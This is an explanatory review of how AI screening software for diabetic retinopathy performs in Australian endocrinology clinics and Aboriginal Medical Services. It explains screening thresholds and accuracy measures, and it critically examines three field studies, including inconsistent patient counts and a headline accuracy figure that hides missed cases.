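# AI screening for diabetic retinopathy in Indigenous health services and endocrinology clinics: how it performs in routine use

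## Diabetic retinopathy, screening and what the AI systems decide

Diabetic retinopathy (DR) is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Roughly 30% of people with diabetes have it, according to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, and it is a leading cause of preventable blindness among working-age adults. It often causes no symptoms until it threatens sight, so health services screen for it by photographing the retinas of people with diabetes who have noticed nothing wrong and having a trained person read the photographs. Since 2018, some clinics have instead used artificial intelligence (AI) software to read the photographs and report within seconds whether the patient should see an eye specialist. Australian researchers have tried such software in places where people with diabetes already go for other care, including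 Aboriginal Medical Services and hospital endocrinology clinics.

### The disease and its grades

Years of high blood glucose weaken the walls of the retina's capillaries. Small bulges called microaneurysms appear first. The weakened vessels then bleed and leak fluid, and fats from the fluid settle as yellowish spots called hard exudates. Other capillaries close, depriving the patch of retina they supplied of oxygen. If enough of the retina lacks oxygen, it releases growth factors that make new vessels grow. These vessels are fragile and can bleed into the eye, and the scar tissue that forms with them can pull the retina away from the back of the eye. Doctors call the disease non-proliferative before new vessels appear and proliferative afterwards.

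The most commonly used scale, the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale, has five steps: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. Mild means microaneurysms only. Research centres prefer a finer scale from the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS), on which levels 10 to 20 mean no disease or mild disease, 35 to 47 mean moderate disease, and 53 and above mean anything worse. American guidance recommends a yearly check for levels 10 to 20, more frequent checks for levels 35 to 47, and immediate evaluation from level 53.

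Diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina from leaking vessels, is not one of these stages because it can occur at any of them. It threatens the vision people use to read and recognise faces. The swelling is hard to see on a flat photograph because it is a change in thickness. Optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that measures the retina in cross-section, shows it much better. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), OCT showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people, but expert readers recognised it from photographs in only six of them.

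Laser treatment and injections of drugs that block the growth factors protect remaining sight far more reliably than they restore lost sight, so finding the disease early is important. *A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), a study from the remote Pilbara region of Western Australia, cites an estimate that timely detection can prevent 98% of vision loss from the disease. Within 20 years of diagnosis, retinopathy develops in 60% of people with type 2 diabetes and almost everyone with type 1, according to *Adherence to diabetic eye examination guidelines in Australia* (Foreman, Keel and colleagues, 2017).

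### Screening and who reads the photographs

A nurse, health worker or technician seats the patient at a retinal camera and takes one or more pictures of each eye, using drops to widen the pupil if the picture is too dark. Reading the pictures is the skilled part. England has run a national programme since 2003 in which up to three trained graders, in a hierarchy, read two photographs of each eye. In 2017–18 it screened 2.2 million people, 82.7% of those it invited. By 2009–10, DR was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults in England, for the first time in at least five decades. The review in Retinal Physician credits the way the programme was organised as much as the camera.

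In Australia, the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) recommends an eye check every year for Indigenous people with diabetes, among whom retinopathy is more common, and every two years for other Australians without particular risk factors. Once a check finds retinopathy, the interval shortens to as little as three months, and suspected macular oedema or proliferative disease calls for an ophthalmologist within four weeks, as *Diabetic Macular Oedema Guidelines* sets out. Optometrists and ophthalmologists do most of this work. The federal government has tried to involve general practices by paying for retinal photography there through Medicare, the public insurer. Few practices took it up, which Scheetz, Koca and colleagues (2021), in *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, attribute partly to staff lacking the time and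 confidence to read retinal images. Even ophthalmologists looking directly into the eye miss disease. In three studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, they found 33%, 34% and 73% of the disease that the ETDRS standard picked up.

The usual measure of the Australian gap in screening comes from the National Eye Health Survey, whose teams went door to door at 30 sites between March 2015 and April 2016. Foreman and colleagues reported that 52.7% of Indigenous participants with diabetes had met the screening guideline, against 77.5% of non-Indigenous participants. The guideline calls for an eye check every year for Indigenous people and every two years for others, so some of the gap reflects the stricter rule. But 26.2% of the Indigenous group had never had a diabetic eye check, against 15.3% of the non-Indigenous group. In very remote areas, adherence among Indigenous participants was 38%,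 a rough figure because it is based on only 17 people with diabetes. In both groups, nearly three-quarters of those who had missed their checks did not know they needed them.

A newer survey, reported in Kha, Liew and colleagues' *The Australian Eye & Ear Health Survey* (2025), covers people aged 50 and over from August 2022 to July 2025. Among participants with diabetes, 53.6% of Indigenous and 64.5% of non-Indigenous people met the guideline. A larger share of Indigenous participants had ever had a check (81.6%, compared with 71.3%), which suggests that for many Indigenous patients the difficulty is now returning every year. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's page *Screening for diabetic retinopathy among those with self-reported diabetes (2.3.2)* presents these ever-checked figures as the shares checked on time. Kha and colleagues compare their Indigenous result with an earlier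 one of 64%, but the published figure was 52.7%. On the published figures, Indigenous adherence has barely changed and non-Indigenous adherence has dropped, though the institute warns that differences in design rule out a direct comparison. The University of Melbourne's *Eye health measures for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people 2025* repeats that warning.

### Two places to put a camera

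An Aboriginal Medical Service is a primary care service for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, often governed by the community it serves. In remote country, the nearest person qualified to do the yearly check may be a long drive or a flight away. *A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy* also lists few eye professionals, high staff turnover and long waits for someone elsewhere to read the images as obstacles there. It cites a diabetes prevalence of 29% among remote First Nations Australians, and above 50% from the age of 45. Rule, Boyd and colleagues observe in *Systematic review of Retinal Photography Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* that many community-controlled services already have cameras, but that camera use and referral rates remain low. Software that reads the image during the visit would remove the wait and the need for a distant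 reader.

Patients at a hospital endocrinology clinic have less far to travel for an eye check, but it is a separate appointment in another building and easy to skip. They come to have their glucose and insulin managed. All have diabetes or another hormonal disorder, and many have had diabetes for a long time. A camera in the corridor lets staff screen them while they are there for other care, which is called opportunistic screening. Scheetz and colleagues tested one AI system in both settings, at two Melbourne hospitals and at three Perth clinics of the Derbarl Yerrigan Health Service, an Aboriginal Medical Service.

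### From photograph to referral

Most of the systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions that take the brightness and colour of every pixel as input and produce a number. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016), a study from Google, describes how one such system was trained. Fifty-four ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded 128,175 retinal images, with each image receiving three to seven grades. The network had 22 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the function. Training can start from random parameter values, but the Google team got better results by starting with values from a copy of the network already trained to classify objects in ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. A training program went through the retinal images many times, comparing the output for each image with the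 doctors' grade and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The network's early layers combine neighbouring pixels into local features, and later layers combine those into larger ones. Training retains the features that predict the grade, without anyone specifying what a haemorrhage looks like. The final system averaged the outputs of ten such networks.

IDx-DR, the system that Abràmoff and colleagues tested, first uses an algorithm to check each photograph's focus, exposure and field of view, and prompts for a new photograph if any of these is inadequate. Separate detectors then look for microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates, and another algorithm combines their results into one answer. The developers argue that lesions look the same in patients of every ethnicity, so a system that relies on them should be less prone to racial bias.

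A network like Google's outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of referable disease. Someone has to choose the cut-off above which a patient is referred. Gulshan and colleagues chose two and tested them on a set of US screening photographs called EyePACS-1. With the stricter cut-off, the network detected 90.3% of the images with referable disease and cleared 98.1% of the rest; with the looser one, it detected 97.5% and cleared 93.4%. With 683 diseased images among 8,788, the looser cut-off would reduce missed images from about 66 to 17 but increase false alarms from about 154 to 535. Every choice of cut-off involves this trade-off. In commercial products, the manufacturer normally fixes the cut-off, and the clinic receives only a category such as "referable" or "not referable".

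In autonomous use, no human reads the photograph before the result takes effect. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* describes the diagnosis as made "solely by the system without human oversight". *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes a more limited role, in which the system picks out people who need a specialist and the specialist makes the final diagnosis. It adds that the maker of IDx-DR takes on contractual liability for the reading, which is rare in medicine.

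The alternative is to have people check some of the software's results. In the arrangement that English researchers have evaluated, software reads the photographs first, then human graders read all those it flags and a random 10% of those it clears. Scotland has used automated triage since 2011. In the Pilbara, an on-call doctor looked at the images whenever the person running the camera was not a clinician. A grader can dismiss a false alarm in a minute or two, but if nobody checks it, a remote patient may have to travel several hundred kilometres. A cut-off that suits the English arrangement may therefore be wrong for a remote clinic.

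### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have referable DR according to the reference standard, the human grading or examination against which researchers judge the AI. These invented numbers give the system a result for everyone:

| | Referable DR | No referable DR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the patient | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| AI clears the patient | 10 | 810 | 820 |
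| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with referable DR whom the system flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears, here 810 of 900, also 90%. The predictive values are calculated along the table's rows. Of the 180 people with a positive result, 90 have referable DR, a positive predictive value of 50%. Of the 820 people with a negative result, 810 do not have it, a negative predictive value of 98.8%. A test that is right for 90% of people in both groups can still be wrong about half the people it refers, because people without referable DR far outnumber those with it. The predictive values change with how common referable DR is in the clinic.

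Real trials give similar results. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's product, AEYE-DS, in a group where 12.3% had referable disease. Sensitivity was 93%, specificity 91% and negative predictive value 99%, but positive predictive value was only 60%.

Papers also report the area under the curve (AUC), which summarises performance across every possible cut-off. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A clinic uses only one cut-off, so it cannot work out from the AUC alone how many patients it will miss. Some studies count photographs, while others count patients and classify each by the worse eye, and the two methods can give different figures for the same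 clinic.

### Four meanings of "referable"

Sensitivity depends on the threshold for referral, and the studies use four. The lowest is any retinopathy. *Automated Identification of Diabetic Retinopathy Using Deep Learning* describes an early system that used this threshold, sorting eyes into healthy and diseased.

| Threshold | What counts as positive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any retinopathy | Mild disease or worse | *Automated Identification of Diabetic Retinopathy Using Deep Learning* |
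| "More than mild" | ETDRS level 35 or higher, or macular oedema | Abràmoff and colleagues; Dvey-Aharon and colleagues |
| International moderate | Moderate disease or worse; some studies add macular oedema | Gulshan and colleagues; *A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy* |
| English pre-proliferative | ETDRS level 43 or higher, or macular oedema | Scheetz and colleagues |

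"More than mild" and "moderate or worse" describe nearly the same referral threshold. The English threshold is higher. If the software flags a patient at ETDRS level 35 with no oedema, the same output from the same photograph is a correct referral under the American definition, which raises sensitivity, but a false alarm under the English one, which lowers specificity.

Referring every patient with any retinopathy would overwhelm many services. *Working Towards Eye Health Equity for Indigenous Australians with Diabetes* cites national survey data in which 39% of Indigenous Australians with diabetes had some retinopathy, but three-quarters of those cases were minimal or mild. Referral for any retinopathy would therefore send about 39 in every 100 people with diabetes to a specialist, while referral only for disease worse than mild would send about 10.

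Studies differ in how they handle macular oedema. Gulshan and colleagues used hard exudates near the centre of the retina as a proxy for it, while the Pilbara study left it out because two of its three systems do not report it. Some papers give separate results for "vision-threatening" disease, which meant severe or proliferative retinopathy in the Pilbara study and also included macular oedema in the IDx-DR trial.

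### The first validations and the systems now cleared

The 2016 Google study made the field widely known. Its algorithm had an AUC of 0.991 on EyePACS-1 and 0.990 on Messidor-2, a public set of photographs from three French hospitals. Both sets were collections of existing images, and the accuracy figures cover only photographs that ophthalmologists had judged fully gradable, 88% of the total in EyePACS-1. The paper left open whether the algorithm would work in a clinic or improve care.

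Between January and July 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues tested IDx-DR on 900 people at ten American primary care practices, none of them previously diagnosed with retinopathy. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures and OCT scans of the same patients, which an independent reading centre graded. Of the 819 people with usable results from both the system and the reading centre, 198 had more than mild disease, and the system flagged 173 of them. The reported sensitivity was 87.2%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 81.8% to 91.2%. Specificity was 90.7%, after the researchers corrected for deliberately recruiting people with poorly controlled diabetes. The system gave a result for 96.1% of the people whom the reading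 centre could grade, though nearly a quarter needed dilating drops first.

An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on stored images. The authors attribute the drop to less practised photographers, a less selected group of patients, and a tougher reference standard, which covered more than twice the area of retina and could show swelling. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the company away from the results. Only three of the 819 participants were American Indian or Alaskan Native.

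The trial led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore) in April 2018, making it the first authorised autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. EyeArt followed in 2020, then AEYE-DS. According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record, the agency cleared a fourth system, iPredict-DR, on 2 July 2026 as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. PharmaShots' *iHealthScreen Reports FDA Clearance of iPredict-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* states that the system is used to detect more than mild disease in adults with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, the same limits that apply to IDx-DR. Many long-standing patients in a hospital diabetes clinic would fall outside these limits.

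Europe has more products on sale. Grzybowski and Jin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Devices for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in the European Union*, counted 13 certified systems in October 2025. Some were supported by prospective, multicentre studies, others by little more than tests on old images. Approval has not led to much use, at least in the US, where Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, who sell a competing system, estimate that the first two systems account for less than 0.1% of screening.

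### Kinds of evidence

Tests on stored images cost the least and provide the most plentiful evidence. When the images come from people and places that played no part in building the system, researchers call the test external validation. These tests can be very large, and they allow fair comparisons because every system reads the same images. One English comparison, summarised in the review in Retinal Physician, ran eight certified systems on images from 201,438 screening visits. Sensitivity for referable DR ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, and the systems wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people without any retinopathy. That spread among approved products is a reason to distrust any statement about the accuracy of "AI" in general. Tests on stored images also don't show how a system performs under clinic conditions, such as with a new camera, a hurried operator, or a patient with cataracts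 who cannot keep still.

In a silent trial, clinic staff photograph their own patients and the software analyses the images, but nobody acts on its output. The IDx-DR trial was in effect a silent trial, since clinic staff never saw the results. A field study uses the results in ordinary care. In the one that Scheetz and colleagues ran, patients received a printed report on the spot, with a referral if the findings called for it, and the researchers telephoned three months later to find out who had attended their referral. Field studies tend to be small, and the people who decline to take part may differ from those who agree, but no other kind of accuracy study also shows how a service handles the results.

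None of these designs can show that patients do better with the software than without it. That takes a randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to AI screening or usual care. In one such trial, of young people with diabetes, 100% of the AI group completed an eye examination, against 22% of those given an ordinary referral. The AI photograph, taken at the visit, counted as the examination, so the result is strong evidence that AI screening is convenient but weaker evidence that it protects eyesight. Outcome trials of AI devices are scarce across medicine. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that, of 1,357 AI devices with FDA authorisation, 34 were linked to registered prospective trials and three had been tested against outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

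## Field accuracy: the Australian studies in endocrinology clinics and Aboriginal Medical Services

Scheetz and colleagues' study in Melbourne and Perth is the second of three clinic studies by the same research group. Researchers at the Centre for Eye Research Australia (CERA) in Melbourne and their collaborators in Guangzhou built an AI system, tested it on stored photographs, and then tested successive versions in Australian clinics between 2017 and 2023. The group was testing its own system each time, and the cameras, patients and software changed between studies, but the series still allows a rough comparison of the system's performance on stored images and in clinics.

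### The test on stored photographs

Li and colleagues (2018), in *An Automated Grading System for Detection of Vision-Threatening Referable Diabetic Retinopathy*, built software to detect referable disease by the English threshold. Of their 106,244 photographs, they used 71,043 from China to build the software and check it internally. The other 35,201 came from population studies of Malays, white Australians and Indigenous Australians, and were not used to build it.

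Keel, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Feasibility and patient acceptability of a novel artificial intelligence-based screening model*, describe how 21 ophthalmologists graded the Chinese photographs. Each had first shown good agreement with an experienced colleague on 180 test images. Different ophthalmologists graded each photograph in turn until three grades agreed. The software consisted of four Inception-v3 neural networks. One classified retinopathy, one classified macular oedema, and the other two judged whether the photograph was good enough for each of those classifications. Unlike Google's network, all four were trained from scratch.

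On the Chinese photographs held back for checking, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity was 91.4%. On photographs from other populations, sensitivity fell to 92.5% and specificity rose to 98.5%. These photographs covered 14,520 eyes, and the software missed about 30 of the 401 with referable disease. Specificity probably rose largely because of who was in the population studies. Only 904 of the eyes had any retinopathy, and healthy retinas are easy to classify correctly. By comparison, 18.5% of the Chinese training images showed referable retinopathy.

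Performance also varied between populations. Keel and colleagues report AUCs of 0.989 for Chinese images, 0.969 for white Australians, 0.962 for Malays and 0.937 for Indigenous Australians, but did not publish the data behind these figures.

### A pilot in two hospital clinics

The first clinic study took place in the endocrinology departments of St Vincent's Hospital in Melbourne and University Hospital Geelong, over the equivalent of 13 clinic days in the second half of 2017. The team invited 128 adults and 96 agreed. Most of those who declined had recently had an eye test or had one booked. The participants had a mean age of 44 and had lived with diabetes for 18 years on average. A quarter had gone more than a year without a diabetic eye check.

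The team took one photograph of each eye, without dilating drops, and uploaded the images to an online version of the software, which produced a one-page report while the patient waited. This took about seven minutes. The same photographs went to a grading centre, and the patient received the human graders' result within two weeks.

Keel and colleagues report a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 93.7%, but the sensitivity is based on only 13 patients who needed referral. Screening correctly referred 12 of them and missed one, and it also referred five patients unnecessarily. Two of the 12 were referred for poor vision on a letter chart, a test that did not involve the software. Without those two, the software found 10 of 11 people with referable retinopathy, or 91%, with a 95% confidence interval from 59% to almost 100%. The specificity is consistent with a total of 93 people, so the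 calculation seems to leave out the three whose photographs the software could not read in either eye. Human graders could read photographs of at least one eye in all 96.

All five false alarms were in people with mild retinopathy. The patient the software missed had proliferative disease that was stable after laser treatment. An eye doctor was presumably already looking after this patient, so the miss was less dangerous than the grade suggests, but long-standing patients like this one are common in hospital diabetes clinics.

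Of the 96 patients, 92 were satisfied or very satisfied with the arrangement. A month later the researchers could reach only 55 of them, of whom 43 preferred the automated result to the human one. The other 12 preferred human grading, and the six who gave a reason all said they trusted it more.

### Five clinics and three cameras

The second study, by Scheetz and colleagues, ran from March 2018 to May 2019 and added Aboriginal patients. The software now ran offline, on a laptop beside the camera, so it could work where the internet connection was poor. It also checked for glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration, two other common causes of sight loss. The developers had used more than 200,000 images from China for each disease.

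Two of the five clinics were endocrinology outpatient departments, at Box Hill Hospital and St Vincent's. The other three were Derbarl Yerrigan clinics in Perth, two of them general practices (Maddington and Mirrabooka) and one a walk-in eye clinic (East Perth). The patients were all from city clinics and some had come to have their eyes checked, so the results apply only loosely to a remote primary care clinic.

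Staff invited 456 people and screened 236, just over half. The team recorded why 206 people refused, and 105 of them had recently had an eye test. That should have left many overdue patients among those screened, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. The share of participants whose last diabetic eye check was more than a year earlier is 56% in the text and 29% in the table of patient characteristics.

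Nurses, optometrists and Aboriginal health workers at the clinics took the photographs. The protocol was one 45-degree photograph of each eye, centred on the macula and taken without dilating drops, with another attempt if the first was poor. Staff at St Vincent's, Maddington and Mirrabooka used a Digital Retinography System camera, those at Box Hill used a Canon, and those in East Perth used a Topcon. The printed report included advice to see an optometrist or ophthalmologist if the software had found a previously undiagnosed case of one of the three diseases. Poor vision in either eye also led to a referral.

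For the reference standard, two graders certified by England's National Health Service read the same photographs as the software, and two retinal specialists settled their disagreements. The study therefore measured how well the software agreed with experts looking at the same single picture. The graders could not see disease outside the frame or swelling too slight to show on a flat image, so patients with only such disease counted as healthy. The IDx-DR trial was a harder test because it used wider photographs and OCT scans, and its sensitivity is not directly comparable with the figures below.

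### What the software got right and wrong

| Human grade | AI: no referable DR | AI: referable DR | AI: ungradable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No referable DR | 150 | 21 | 0 | 171 |
| Referable DR | 1 | 31 | 0 | 32 |
| Ungradable | 7 | 22 | 4 | 33 |
| Total | 158 | 74 | 4 | 236 |

The top two rows give the published accuracy. The software flagged 31 of the 32 people with referable disease, a sensitivity of 96.9% (95% confidence interval 83.8% to 99.9%). It cleared 150 of the 171 people without it, a specificity of 87.7% (81.8% to 92.2%). Of the 52 people it flagged in those rows, 31 had referable disease.

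Scheetz and colleagues point out that both results exceed the FDA's endpoints for systems of this kind, 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. But both confidence intervals extend below those endpoints. With 32 diseased patients, the study was too small to show that the software would meet them reliably.

The third row contains the 33 people (14% of the total) for whom the graders had no usable result, because of small pupils in 21 cases and cataract in seven. Their median age was 65, compared with 56 for the rest, and their median duration of diabetes was 20 years, compared with 13. The researchers excluded them from the main analysis, along with anyone who had one unreadable eye and no disease in the other. They kept people who had one unreadable eye and referable disease in the other.

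The software gave a result far more often than the graders did. It labelled four people ungradable, flagged 22 of the remaining 29 and cleared seven. Some of the 22 may have been flagged only because a photograph was unreadable. The team had decided in advance to count an unreadable photograph of either eye as a positive result, because Australian guidelines call for referral when an examiner cannot see the retina. This rule may also explain why the paper lists nine referrals for ungradable images but only four people as ungradable.

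The seven cleared patients are a bigger worry, because they went home with a reassuring report based on photographs that two trained graders could not read. The published negative predictive value of 99.3% leaves them out. Depending on how many of the seven had referable disease, the software correctly cleared between 150 and 157 of 158 people. At the lower figure, one in 20 of the people it cleared would have had disease that needed a specialist.

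### Best case, worst case and a shifting count

The researchers recalculated the results twice to see how much the 33 exclusions could matter. Treating all 33 patients as free of referable disease gave a sensitivity of 93.5% and a specificity of 76.1%. Treating all 33 as having it gave a sensitivity of 85.9% and a specificity of 86.6%. The true figures probably lie between these, since some older patients with long-standing diabetes would have referable disease, but it is unlikely that all 33 did.

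These bounds do not quite follow from the table above. If the 33 had no referable disease, the sensitivity should stay at 31 out of 32, because nobody has joined the diseased group. The published 93.5% matches 29 out of 31, and the other three bounds fit the same count. The table of patient characteristics lists 30 people with referable disease, so the paper contains three different counts of diseased patients (30, 31 and 32). The counts differ by only one or two people, but in a group this small that moves the sensitivity by more than three percentage points. The study supports the conclusion that the software missed few of the cases graders could see, but not that it finds 97% of them.

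The results also differed between the two kinds of clinic. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Clinics | Referable DR flagged | Others cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Endocrinology | 11 of 11 (100%) | 129 of 141 (91.5%) |
| Aboriginal Medical Service | 20 of 21 (95.2%) | 21 of 30 (70.0%) |

The difference in sensitivity amounts to one patient, which is too small to be meaningful. The difference in specificity is unlikely to be due to chance, because a gap this wide would occur only about three times in a thousand if the software were equally specific in both settings. Its cause is harder to establish, partly because the East Perth clinic used a camera that none of the others did. The software wrongly flagged nine of the 30 Aboriginal patients who did not have referable disease.

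### Twenty-eight referrals

The software flagged 74 people, but staff referred only 28, because they made referrals only for new findings. Ten of the referrals were for retinopathy, nine for unreadable photographs, four for suspected glaucoma, four for poor vision and one for macular degeneration.

Three months later, the researchers telephoned the 28 people who had been referred, trying each up to three times, and reached 15. Nine of those 15 (60%) had been to an optometrist or ophthalmologist. Attendance among all 28 was between 32%, if none of the other 13 went, and 79%, if all of them did. The 60% is probably too high, because people who do not answer the telephone may well be less likely to keep appointments.

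Of the patients who had an eye examination because of retinopathy or an unreadable photograph, two reported that it found referable retinopathy, one reported a cataract and three reported nothing wrong. The paper gives the size of this group as five but lists six outcomes. The study screened 236 people over 14 months, but eye examinations confirmed only two new cases of referable retinopathy. There may have been more among the people who were not reached. Scheetz and colleagues attribute the small number of new cases to accepting people who had recently had an eye check, whom a real service would not screen again so soon.

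Forgetting was the most common reason for not going, mentioned five times. Lack of time was mentioned twice, and cost and a long trip overseas once each. All of these patients had heard the result from a staff member and taken home a printed copy. The researchers conclude that the screening clinic should book the appointment itself, and they cite evidence that appointment letters and text messages improve attendance.

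### What the staff thought

A researcher who had not helped develop the software interviewed eight people involved in the screening: two endocrinologists, an ophthalmologist, three nurses, an optometrist and an Aboriginal health worker. The interviewees found the software easy to use and the immediate report helpful. Of the 207 patients who completed a questionnaire, 194 were satisfied or extremely satisfied.

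Most of the staff's complaints concerned the study rather than the software. Explaining the research and obtaining consent took time that busy clinics lacked, and the equipment often stood in a shared waiting area or a borrowed office. Other difficulties would remain in routine use. Small pupils made some patients hard to photograph, and someone had to move each image from the camera to the laptop before the software could read it. Several staff felt they knew too little about eyes to explain an abnormal result to the patient, even though training averaged three hours of individual teaching and four supervised clinic sessions. Some screened too few patients to get much practice.

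When asked what a permanent service would need, the screening staff mostly wanted a single device that took the photograph and analysed it in one step. The doctors were more concerned with a clear route for patients who needed follow-up. Both groups said more evidence of accuracy would increase their trust, and some of the screening staff wanted a clinician to confirm the results. Only one of the eight was an Aboriginal health worker, so the interviews provide little evidence of how staff at Aboriginal Medical Services in particular saw the system.

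### A camera that patients operate themselves

The third study used a device close to what the screening staff had asked for. Joseph, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening*, enrolled 863 people between August 2021 and June 2023. The sites were two general practices and two endocrinology clinics in Victoria and an Aboriginal medical centre in Western Australia, according to *Using AI to screen for diabetic retinopathy in Australia* (2025), an article in the British optometry magazine OT. The camera and the software now formed one system. Patients sat at it in the waiting room and followed recorded voice prompts to position themselves. The camera then focused and took a 50-degree photograph of each eye without drops. Afterwards, patients received a printout with a code that opened the results on their phones.

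CERA's press release, *AI scans accurately detect diabetic eye disease in Australian trial*, describes software trained on more than 200,000 images graded by 21 ophthalmologists. That matches the description of the 2018–19 system, so the clearest differences between the second and third studies are in how the photographs were taken. The third study used a different camera and a slightly wider view, and patients took the photographs themselves instead of a trained operator.

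The patients differed as well. People with diabetes could join from age 18, and those without it from age 50. The press release wrongly describes all the participants as having diabetes. The wider intake makes sense because the device also looked for glaucoma and macular degeneration, and the group published a separate report on glaucoma from general practices, *Prospective pragmatic trial of automated retinal photography and AI glaucoma screening*. But including people without diabetes in a study of diabetic retinopathy adds participants who cannot have the disease and should be easy for the software to clear.

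*Artificial intelligence system for opportunistic screen of common eye diseases*, an ANZCTR trial registration that appears to belong to this study, lists five sites in Victoria, none in Western Australia, and an expected 500 participants in six months. The team submitted it retrospectively, so it is weak evidence that the analysis followed a plan fixed in advance. The reference standard it describes is much like the earlier one. Two eye clinicians read the same photographs, and a third decides when they disagree.

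Joseph and colleagues report a sensitivity of 83.7% (95% confidence interval 78.2% to 88.3%) and a specificity of 96.1% (94.7% to 97.2%). Their abstract does not give the grade at which disease became referable. The software judged 13.4% of images ungradable and the human graders 15.6%, a far smaller difference than in the second study. Patients with referable disease or ungradable images received a referral.

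The team probably calculated accuracy per eye rather than per patient. The confidence intervals are narrow enough to imply roughly 1,200 observations, about 220 of them with referable disease, but the trial had only 863 participants. Two eyes each would make 1,726, so the calculation probably also leaves out some eyes, most likely those with unreadable photographs. If the team did count eyes, the sensitivity per patient could be somewhat higher than 83.7%, because someone with disease in both eyes is referred if the software detects it in either one.

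The abstract reports one combined result for all five sites, so it does not show whether specificity was again lower at the Aboriginal medical centre than elsewhere. The second study left that question open for First Nations patients.

### How 93.3% accuracy can hide one missed case in six

Both the press release and the OT article lead with a different number, an accuracy of 93%, and neither gives the sensitivity. CERA does list false negatives among the things that need improvement. The 93.3% is overall accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, whether the person has the disease or not. It is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how many people fall into each group:

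accuracy = (share with disease × sensitivity) + (share without disease × specificity)

At the trial's sensitivity and specificity, accuracy is 93.3% when 22.6% of the results belong to the diseased group. Out of 1,000 results, 226 would show referable disease, and the software would flag 189 of these and miss 37, or about one in six. It would correctly clear 744 of the other 774 and wrongly flag 30. Accuracy is high despite the missed cases because 744 of the 933 correct results come from eyes without referable disease.

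Accuracy becomes even less informative where disease is rarer. In the endocrinology clinics of the second study, 141 of the 152 people whom the graders could classify had no referable disease. Software that reported "no referable disease" for every patient would have been right about 92.8% of them, close to the headline figure of 93.3%, without finding a single case. Ranking studies by accuracy can also give the wrong order for a clinic whose main concern is missed disease. In the second study the software was right about 181 of 203 people, or 89.2%, which is below 93.3%, but it missed only one of 32 patients with disease.

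### Which differences are larger than chance

| Study | Setting | Referable cases | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, external test | Stored images | 401 eyes | 92.5% (90–95%) | 98.5% (98–99%) |
| Keel and colleagues | Two endocrinology clinics | 13 people, two of them with poor vision only | 92.3% (64–100%) | 93.7% (86–98%) |
| Scheetz and colleagues | Two endocrinology clinics, three Aboriginal Medical Service clinics | 32 people | 96.9% (84–100%) | 87.7% (82–92%) |
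| Joseph and colleagues | General practice, endocrinology, one Aboriginal medical centre | About 220, probably eyes | 83.7% (78–88%) | 96.1% (95–97%) |

The pilot is too small to show whether its sensitivity differs from that of any of the other studies, because its confidence interval runs from poor to perfect.

The evidence that sensitivity fell between the second study (96.9%) and the third (83.7%) is inconclusive. The two intervals overlap, and if the true sensitivity had been the same in both studies, a gap of this size would still appear about six times in 100, just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. With the alternative count of 29 out of 31 for the second study, the gap would be well within the range of chance. The evidence for a fall from the stored-image result is stronger. The software found 92.5% of 401 diseased eyes in those images, and a drop from there to 83.7%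 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The trial therefore suggests that the system finds less disease when patients photograph themselves in a waiting room than it did on archived images. However, the software and perhaps the referral threshold had changed in the meantime, so the setting may not account for all of the fall.

The differences in specificity are clearer. Specificity was 96.1% in the third study and 87.7% in the second, both below the 98.5% from the stored images. False alarms were common among the 51 patients from an Aboriginal Medical Service in the second study, but should be rare among the people without diabetes in the third. Either group could shift its study's overall specificity by several points, even with the same software.

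A stricter cut-off would also produce lower sensitivity and higher specificity, as Google's two cut-offs did in 2016. The developers may have adjusted theirs between the two studies to reduce false alarms. The small change in AUC, from 0.92 to 0.899, cannot be used to test this idea. An AUC normally covers every cut-off, but in both papers it is just the average of the sensitivity and the specificity, which is what the calculation yields when the only input is a yes or a no for each case. These two values therefore contain no information about other cut-offs and are not comparable with the 0.989 from the original Chinese images.

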